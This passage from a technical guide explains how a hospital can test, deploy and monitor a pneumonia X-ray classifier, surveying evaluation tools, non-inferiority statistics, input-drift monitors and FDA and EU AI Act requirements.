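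The same guide describes a coverage check, which marks images with few close neighbours in the embedding space. In its adaptive version, the user chooses what percentage of images to mark, so the number marked doesn't measure the dataset's quality. The check also can't detect conditions that are missing from the dataset.

Some advice on these scores suits training data better than test data. The *dataeval Bias Tutorial* for checkmaite, a tool that runs DataEval's checks, recommends adding or removing data to even out skewed factors. If the hospital did this to its random test sample, the sample would no longer match the real mix of patients.

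DataEval is under active development, with version 1.2.1 released in November 2026.

### Altering images

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), from the software company Kitware, produces altered copies of images. The user chooses the type of change and its strength. The first stable release, *v1.0.0*, offers 27 types, including blur, noise, brightness and contrast, and works only on still images. Kitware's *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)* also mentions changes to a camera's focal length and aperture. Those could be useful to a factory, but not for X-ray images, because an X-ray machine has no lens.

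NRTK cannot show whether an altered image resembles one from a real machine, so radiologists would have to judge that. The hospital would also need its own code to find and remove the corner marker and to make the control edits.

NRTK does not measure the model's performance either. Version 0.27.0 removed its scoring functions, and the documentation recommends a separate library, MAITE, for evaluation.

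### Common interfaces and repeatable runs

MAITE (Modular AI Trustworthy Engineering) lets different testing tools use the same datasets and models. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology develops it under the Joint AI Test and Evaluation Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme of the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The same office funds DataEval, and Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes NRTK as a component of the programme.

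For each item, a MAITE dataset for image classification returns the image, its label and its metadata, including an identifier. Any Python class with the right methods qualifies, so the hospital can write a small wrapper around its existing files. MAITE's "predict" function returns the model's outputs, while "evaluate" also computes a measure such as accuracy. MAITE cannot show whether the test is well designed, since a dataset can fit the interface even if the same patients appear in its tuning and test sets.

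MAITE reached version 0.10.5 in November 2026, but other tools don't always support the latest version. For example, release *0.8.1* of xaitk-jatic, a package that makes saliency maps, supports MAITE 0.9.2. MAITE's *Changelog* (2025) records at least one earlier update that broke existing code, so the staff should check that their versions work together before they start.

*A Modular Pipeline for Rapidly Evaluating Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (Tagscherer, de Boer and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvalBlocks, a tool for comparing medical encoders. The user lists datasets, encoders and tests in one configuration file, and a single command runs all the tests. EvalBlocks computes each encoder's embeddings once and stores them for reuse. It then trains simple classifiers, including a linear probe, on the embeddings and reports accuracy and AUC.

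The team tried it with five encoders, including DINOv2 and DINOv3, on CT and MRI scans of the lungs, pancreas and prostate. Two medical encoders, CT-FM and Curia, did best on the pancreas, while another, UMedPT, was slightly more accurate on the lungs. On the pancreas scans, two common ways of plotting Curia's embeddings showed no clusters, but a third, which used the labels, clearly separated the two classes. A plot without clusters is therefore weak evidence that an encoder has missed the disease. The third plot can also mislead, because a method that uses labels may separate its own training images by chance when the embeddings have many dimensions.

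EvalBlocks currently handles only classification with frozen encoders. It could provide the linear-probe baseline for the pneumonia model, but the hospital would have to add a component to test the LoRA version.

### Examining outputs and internals together

BlueGlass is a framework from Intel Labs for combining tests of a model's answers with analysis of its internal values (Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl, *BlueGlass*, 2025). Its main parts are an "interceptor" that gives access to chosen points inside the model, a "recorder" that saves the values there, and a "patcher" that changes them while the model runs. A developer could use the recorder to collect data for a sparse autoencoder, then use the patcher to switch off a direction that seems to represent a metal token.

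The team used the framework to study models that locate objects in images. Grounding DINO, which accepts text descriptions of objects, had an average precision of 48.5 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, but only 22.1 on EuroCity Persons, which shows pedestrians in street scenes. A detector fine-tuned separately on each dataset scored 58.3 on COCO and 66.4 on EuroCity Persons. The team left out several other models because their answers were wrong or impossible to convert into a standard format. Nandigramwar and colleagues also trained probes on successive layers of two detectors, and found that the features changed abruptly from general to task-specific.

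BlueGlass can't show what a model's internal component means. Its published case studies also cover only object detection, so a hospital would have to adapt a research framework to a new task.

### Packaged benchmarks

WILDS is a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, including the Camelyon17, iWildCam and FMoW datasets mentioned earlier. It comes with fixed training and test sets, so developers can compare adaptation methods on the same data. Results on WILDS do not show how a model will perform at a particular hospital.

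*AVA-Bench* (Chowdhury, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tests which visual abilities an encoder has, and removes the shift between training and test questions. A common way to test encoders is to attach a language model and ask questions about images, but the model may answer wrongly because a question needs more than one ability or differs from the questions used in training.

To separate the causes, the team assembled about 218,000 image-question pairs from 26 datasets. Each pair tests one of 14 abilities, such as counting, reading text or judging depth. If a question asks how far away a car is, a box marks the car so that the encoder doesn't have to find it. For each ability, 80% of the pairs are for training and 20% for testing, with the same types of object and the same range of answers in both. The team kept the encoder frozen and trained only a connector, which passes the embeddings to the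 language model, and a LoRA correction to the language model.

Every encoder judged the relative positions of objects well when boxes marked them. Without boxes, the encoders that were worse at locating objects did worse, so their problem was locating objects rather than spatial reasoning. SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2, all trained with text, had the best average ranks, while DINOv2 was especially good at recognising which way an object faces. The encoders differed little in how well they located large objects, but differed more as the objects got smaller.

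The team also replaced a language model with 7 billion parameters with one of 0.5 billion. The encoders' ranking stayed similar, and the evaluation took about an eighth of the GPU time, which makes comparing many encoders more practical.

An encoder can score low on AVA-Bench even if it has the ability being tested, because the connector can lose information that the encoder captured. On a test of telling similar species and aircraft apart, a linear probe on DINOv2's features was 66.3% accurate before the connector and 25.7% after it. The benchmark also contains no X-rays, so the second hospital could use it at most to choose which encoders to try.

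### Matching tools to checks

| Check | Tool | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies shared by tuning and test sets | FiftyOne, DataEval | Images, with the sets marked | Groups of similar images to inspect |
| Wrong labels | FiftyOne, Cleanlab, DataEval | Labels, with model outputs or embeddings | Labels to reread |
| Labels associated with a machine or site | DataEval | Labels and metadata | A score for each factor |
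| Invariance to blur, noise or contrast | NRTK with MAITE | Images, settings and a model | Altered images and the model's answers |
| Frozen encoders compared on medical images | EvalBlocks | Labelled images and encoders | Accuracy, AUC and plots |
| Reliance on internal features | BlueGlass | A model and images | Saved internal values and the effects of changing them |
| Adaptation methods under known shifts | WILDS | A model or training method | Scores on shifted test sets |
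| Separate visual abilities | AVA-Bench | An encoder | A score for each ability |

### One run on the pneumonia model

Suppose the second hospital wants to test the model on its 2,884 labelled X-rays in a way that a third hospital could repeat. The staff rehearse the whole process on the tuning set and fix any mistakes there, then run it once on the locked test set:

1. They convert the X-rays to the format the model expects and write a MAITE wrapper that returns each image with its label, coded patient number, type of machine and the patient's age.
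2. They compute a checksum for every file and give the dataset a version number. They use FiftyOne to look for copies across the sets, inspect the matches and save a list of any X-rays they remove.
3. They use DataEval to look for failed conversions, such as completely black images, and to measure associations between the labels and the metadata.
4. They run the adapted model and the linear-probe baseline through MAITE, and save the predicted probability for every X-ray.
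5. They make blurred and noisy copies with NRTK, make copies without the marker or the lungs with their own code, and run both models again.
6. A script calculates the four acceptance criteria and their confidence intervals from the saved probabilities, and puts the results into a report.

The report must record enough detail for someone else to follow the same steps.

| Item | What to record | Why it matters |
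|---|---|---|
| Model | Name and version of the encoder, checksum of the adapted weights, score above which it flags an X-ray | Retraining with a new seed produces a different model |
| Data | Dataset version, checksums, conditions of use, labelling rules, removed X-rays | DataEval's outlier flags depend on which other images are in the dataset |
| Preprocessing | File conversion, cropping, image size, brightness range | The same X-ray can reach the model as a different set of numbers |
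| Seeds | Seeds for adaptation, sampling, image changes and the bootstrap | DataEval's balance scores can vary slightly between runs without a fixed seed |
| Prompts | Exact class descriptions, or the questions and answer settings for a vision-language model | The wording changed CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet |
| Software and hardware | Version of every package, type of processor | Bugs and small differences in arithmetic can change results |

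Package versions matter because a bug in one version can distort a check's results. For example, NRTK *v1.0.4* fixed a bug that could give images the wrong names in one type of object-detection dataset. With the wrong names, a comparison of the model's predictions before and after blurring could pair two different images.

The third hospital may not be allowed to see the second hospital's X-rays. The second hospital can still share its code, settings and a few public X-rays with the model's expected probabilities, so that the third hospital can check its installation. Tiny differences in the probabilities are normal on different hardware, and can change whether an X-ray is flagged if its probability is very close to the threshold. The third hospital can then repeat the procedure on its own X-rays. If its results differ, the cause could be its patients or X-ray machines rather than a mistake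 in the original test.

### Checks that still need custom work

Tools for finding duplicates and producing standard image changes are fairly mature, but medical images have less ready-made support. Tagscherer and colleagues built EvalBlocks because they knew of no comparable tool for medical imaging, and they have yet to add tasks such as outlining a tumour. For the dependence criterion, the hospital has to produce realistic X-rays without the lungs or with healthy ones, and a general tool for blur and noise is not enough for that.

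Software also can't measure something if researchers haven't worked out how to measure it. DataEval (2026) lists covariate shift, label shift and concept drift among the changes it can quantify, but the hospital would still need new labels to find out how many more errors the model makes. No package can calculate how far an X-ray is from a closed pretraining dataset either.

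## Deciding whether to deploy, and checking afterwards

The second hospital now has an estimate and a confidence interval for each acceptance criterion, and must decide what counts as a pass. Suppose the model flags 787 of the 865 test X-rays with pneumonia. Its measured sensitivity is 91%, above the minimum of 90%, but its true sensitivity could easily be just over 89%.

A strict rule would pass the model only if a one-sided 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is at least 90%. The model would then have to flag about 92% of the 865 X-rays. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would pass only about 5% of the time, and one with 93% would pass more than 90% of the time. But a model with a true sensitivity of 91%, which is good enough, would fail about three times in four.

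The problem is worse for small slices. With 173 pneumonia X-rays from portable machines, the model would have to flag about 90% to show that its sensitivity there is at least 85%. A model with a true sensitivity of 88% would reach that figure only about a quarter of the time. If the result is unclear, the staff can label more portable X-rays, or approve the model only for fixed machines and change the conditions of use to match.

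### Showing that the model is not much worse

The hospital may also want to know whether the model works nearly as well on its own X-rays as it did at the first hospital. A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that target accuracy is lower than source accuracy by more than a fixed margin, and the model passes only if the data are strong evidence against this. The staff choose the margin before the test. If p is accuracy and n the number of independent images, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the difference is approximately

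(p_target − p_source) − 1.645 √(p_source(1 − p_source)/n_source + p_target(1 − p_target)/n_target).

The model passes if this bound is above minus the margin.

Suppose a retrained version of the pneumonia model gets about 92% of X-rays right at the first hospital (2,000 patients, one X-ray each) and about 90% right at the second (865 X-rays). The margin is 5 points. If the 865 X-rays are independent, the lower bound on the difference is −2 − 2.0 = −4.0 points, so the model passes. But if they come from 173 patients with five X-rays each, the design effect of 3 from the earlier example means they count as about 288 independent images, and the model fails because the bound falls to −5.1 points.

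The measured accuracies are the same in both cases, so an analyst who overlooked the repeated patients would have passed the model on too little evidence. The best estimate is still a drop of 2 points, so the failure does not show that the model is more than 5 points worse. X-rays from more patients might show whether it is.

An ordinary significance test requires evidence that accuracy differs between the hospitals, whereas a non-inferiority test requires evidence that it hasn't fallen too far. If the hospital tested only 30 X-rays and the model was right about 25, its accuracy would be 83%, nearly 9 points below the source figure. The difference would not be statistically significant, so the staff might conclude that the model works equally well at both hospitals. But the non-inferiority bound would be about −20 points, so the model would clearly fail the non-inferiority test.

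A model with a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 93% would also have an accuracy of 90% at the second hospital, so it could pass the 5-point test while missing far more pneumonias than the hospital allows. The staff should therefore set separate margins for sensitivity and specificity, and keep their absolute minimums.

### The suitability filter

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, propose a way to run a non-inferiority test without target labels. It has four steps:

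1. The developers set aside some labelled source images that they use for neither training nor testing the model. For each image, they compute 12 signals from the model's outputs, such as its highest class probability and the gap between its two highest class scores.
2. They train a correctness estimator, a logistic regression that uses the signals to predict the probability that the model's answer is right.
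3. They apply the estimator to the source test images and to the unlabelled target images, and average its predictions for each set.
4. They compare the two averages with a one-sided non-inferiority test. If the target average is shown to be no more than the margin below the source average, the answer is "suitable". Otherwise it is "inconclusive", because the model may be worse or the sample may be too small.

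The filter may gain little from its 12 signals on a yes-or-no task. If the pneumonia model outputs a single score, all 12 are calculated from that score.

Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three WILDS datasets, two of images and one of text. The table gives the results for the image datasets. The margin was zero, so a model was truly suitable only if it was at least as accurate on the new images as on the test images.

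| Images | Correct decisions | Unsuitable cases called "suitable" |
|---|---|---|
| FMoW (satellite images), same period as training | 81.8% | 2.7% |
| FMoW, later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| RxRx1 (cell microscopy), same experiments as training | 100% | 0% |
| RxRx1, new experiments | 97.5% | 3.1% |

Most of the mistakes on FMoW images from the training period were "inconclusive" results for suitable models, which is the safer kind of error. In nearly 29,000 FMoW experiments, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. However, these experiments reused the same three trained models and 46 overlapping groups of images, so they provide much less evidence than 29,000 independent experiments would. Average accuracy also ranged from about 34% to 68% across the groups, and large differences are easier to detect.

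The filter's guarantee depends on calibration. Let δ be the average predicted correctness minus the true accuracy. To keep the risk of wrongly answering "suitable" at 5%, the test has to use a corrected margin,

m′ = m + δ_source − δ_target.

Suppose the estimator correctly predicts 92% accuracy at the first hospital but predicts 91% at the second, where the true accuracy is 85%. Without a correction, accuracy seems to drop by only 1 point, and a large enough sample would make the model "suitable" under a 5-point margin. Correcting for the estimator's errors of 0 points at the first hospital and 6 at the second changes the margin to 5 + 0 − 6 = −1. The average estimate at the second hospital would then have to be at least 93%, so the result is "inconclusive".

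The guarantee does not hold without a reliable value of δ_target, and finding that value requires target labels. As noted earlier, label-free estimates depend on untestable assumptions. Pouget and colleagues did not correct the margin in their main experiments, and found that the filter often overestimated accuracy on new FMoW images. With a zero margin, this rarely changed the decision, because true accuracy fell faster than the overestimate grew. They report that in a separate test with a 5-point margin, miscalibration raised the rate of wrong "suitable" answers.

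They recommend occasionally collecting a small labelled sample from the user to estimate δ_target. This correction has the same form as prediction-powered inference, but their test treats the estimated δ as exact. With 100 labels and an accuracy of 90%, the estimate could easily be off by 5 points, as much as the whole margin. A hospital that has labels should include this uncertainty in the test, or simply test the model on the labelled X-rays.

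Pouget and colleagues also say that the filter does not handle label shift and that it suits uses where average performance is the main concern. The second hospital could use it as a low-effort warning after deployment, but a "suitable" result would not justify skipping the labelled test.

### Running the model silently

A model that passes a test on last year's X-rays can still fail in daily use. For example, the hospital's system might send it compressed images, or the side view instead of the frontal one. In a silent trial, the model processes every new X-ray as it arrives, but nobody treating the patients sees its flags.

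The radiologists' ordinary readings provide quick labels that the model cannot have influenced. Each reading comes from only one radiologist, so the staff have two radiologists reread a random sample, as they did for the test set.

The staff can also use the times recorded in the trial to work out how much sooner each pneumonia X-ray would have reached a radiologist if the flags had set the order. If radiologists already read most X-rays within ten minutes, the flags can save very little time, however accurate they are.

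A silent trial cannot show how people would respond to the flags. To find out, the hospital could turn the flags on in one part of the emergency department during randomly chosen weeks. Comparing the time to treatment in weeks with and without flags would measure the benefit to patients with pneumonia. The staff should also record how long the other patients wait.

### Referring uncertain cases to a person

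A model can refer the cases where its confidence is lowest to a person instead of classifying every case itself. This is called a referral rule, or selective classification. At the second hospital, a radiologist reads every X-ray anyway, so referral could mean that a doctor looks briefly at uncertain X-rays straight away and decides which queue each one joins.

Suppose the model is wrong about 100 of 1,000 X-rays, and 40 of those errors are among the 100 X-rays with the lowest confidence. If it refers those 100 to a doctor, its accuracy on the remaining 900 is 93.3%, compared with 90% on all 1,000. If the doctor is right about 95 of the referred X-rays, the model and the doctor together make 65 errors instead of 100.

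If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the referred X-rays would contain only about 10 errors, and accuracy on the rest would stay at 90%. Lehmann and colleagues found that referral can stop helping when images are severely corrupted, so the hospital has to test the rule on its own labelled X-rays. It should also track how many cases the rule refers, because a sudden increase means more work for the doctors and may be an early sign that the images have changed.

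### Detecting that the images have changed

Referral by confidence can miss an image that is unlike anything the model was tested on. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, look for such images with a separate foundation model. They compute embeddings of the driving system's training images, then fit a density model, which estimates how common embeddings are in each region of the space. One of their choices is a Gaussian mixture,

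p(z) = π₁N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, Σ_K),

where each N is a normal distribution with its own mean and covariance, and the weights π add up to 1. A new image with a low p(z) counts as unfamiliar. Another choice is a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation from the embeddings to a standard normal distribution. The monitor needs no access to the driving system itself.

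The training images came from Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. The table shows how many unfamiliar images a monitor with a normalising flow wrongly accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of the familiar ones, so lower numbers are better.

| Encoder | Obstacles on the road | Light artificial fog | Heavy artificial fog | Real rain | Real snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 16% | 36% | 0% | 35% | 4% |
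| CLIP (RN50x64) | 37% | 67% | 21% | 22% | 3% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 46% | 83% | 54% | 58% | 28% |

Heavy fog and snow were much easier to detect than light fog and rain. DINOv2 did worst, perhaps because its training rewards similar embeddings for altered views of the same scene. An encoder whose embeddings barely change in fog may be a good base for a classifier, but a monitor can't easily use those embeddings to detect the fog.

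Keser and colleagues conclude that foundation models clearly outperform established detection methods, but the advantage depends on the encoder. GradNorm, which uses the driving network's own gradients, accepted 6% of the heavy-fog images, while a normalising flow on a smaller CLIP encoder accepted 53%.

### Why a change need not be harmful

A monitor of this kind measures how unusual an image is, not whether the model gets it wrong. The Grounding DINO monitor rejected practically every image from a collection of Indian street scenes, so a system that stopped at each unfamiliar image would have been useless there. But the monitor's ranking of the images by familiarity was still somewhat useful. When Keser and colleagues kept only the most familiar quarter of the Indian images, a network that outlines objects scored 49.4%, up from 43.6%, on a measure of overlap with the true outlines.

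The second hospital might buy new machines that take sharper X-rays. The embeddings would change, and with thousands of images even a tiny change would be statistically significant. But the model might be as accurate as before, or more accurate. Under concept shift, the model's errors can increase even though the X-rays look the same.

The hospital should fit its density model to the X-rays from its own validation, so that an alarm means new images differ from those used to test the vision model. Suppose the hospital sets the threshold so that 5% of ordinary X-rays trigger an alarm, and 1 X-ray in 1,000 is truly unusual. If the monitor catches 8 in 10 of the unusual X-rays, then among 10,000 X-rays it flags 8 unusual ones and about 500 ordinary ones, so reviewing every alarm would waste a lot of time.

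The monthly total is more useful. Among 3,600 X-rays, the staff would expect about 180 alarms, with a standard deviation of about 13 if the X-rays are independent. A month with 220 alarms would be a good reason to investigate. The staff should not react to every small excess, because a monthly check with a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a problem has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

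### Late labels and repeat testing

Staff can count the model's flags and unusual images the same day, but may wait weeks for the laboratory results that confirm a diagnosis. These results can also be misleading. Suppose 300 patients have pneumonia and the model flags 270 of them. If doctors order follow-up tests for all 270 but for only half of the 30 the model missed, the records will contain 285 confirmed cases, and the model's sensitivity will appear to be about 95% instead of 90%.

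Seeing the flags may also bias radiologists' own readings towards the model's answers. The hospital can avoid both problems by having two radiologists reread a random sample each month without seeing the flags. A sample of 100 X-rays a month would include about 90 with pneumonia each quarter, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 6 points. This would reveal a serious failure within a few months, but not a 2-point drop in sensitivity.

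Some events call for new tests without waiting for the sample:

| Event | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| New X-ray machine or image-processing software | Labels X-rays from it and tests them as a new slice |
| New rules for diagnosing pneumonia | Relabels a sample and recalculates sensitivity and specificity |
| Retrained model | Repeats all the tests on new X-rays |
| Unexplained rise in flags or unusual images | Labels a random sample of recent X-rays to see whether errors have increased |
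| A year without any of these | Labels a fresh random sample |

The staff should also decide in advance when to switch the flags off. Switching them off safely is easy here, because the radiologists can go back to reading X-rays in the usual order.

### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI before manufacturers can sell it. A manufacturer that wants to update its model later can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each change the plan covers.

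The previous edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), has the same three parts. Its methods section covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. It also states that the guidance is not binding, so manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. Healthcare Dive reported that, under that edition, changes must stay within the device's intended use.

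For example, the pneumonia model's developers could plan to retrain it every year on X-rays from more hospitals and commit to a non-inferiority test each time. They should compare each version with a fixed standard as well as with the previous version. If the test allowed each version to be 2 points less accurate than the last, accuracy could fall by 10 points over five updates even if every update passed.

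In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions the accuracy levels and the metrics they used. The article sets no numerical minimum, so a provider still has to justify what level is appropriate for X-rays.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I. Those laws include the medical device rules, so the later date would apply to the pneumonia model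 if it needs an outside assessment as a medical device. The European Commission may also limit some of the Act's requirements where a product law already gives equivalent protection.

A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date generally has to follow these rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.
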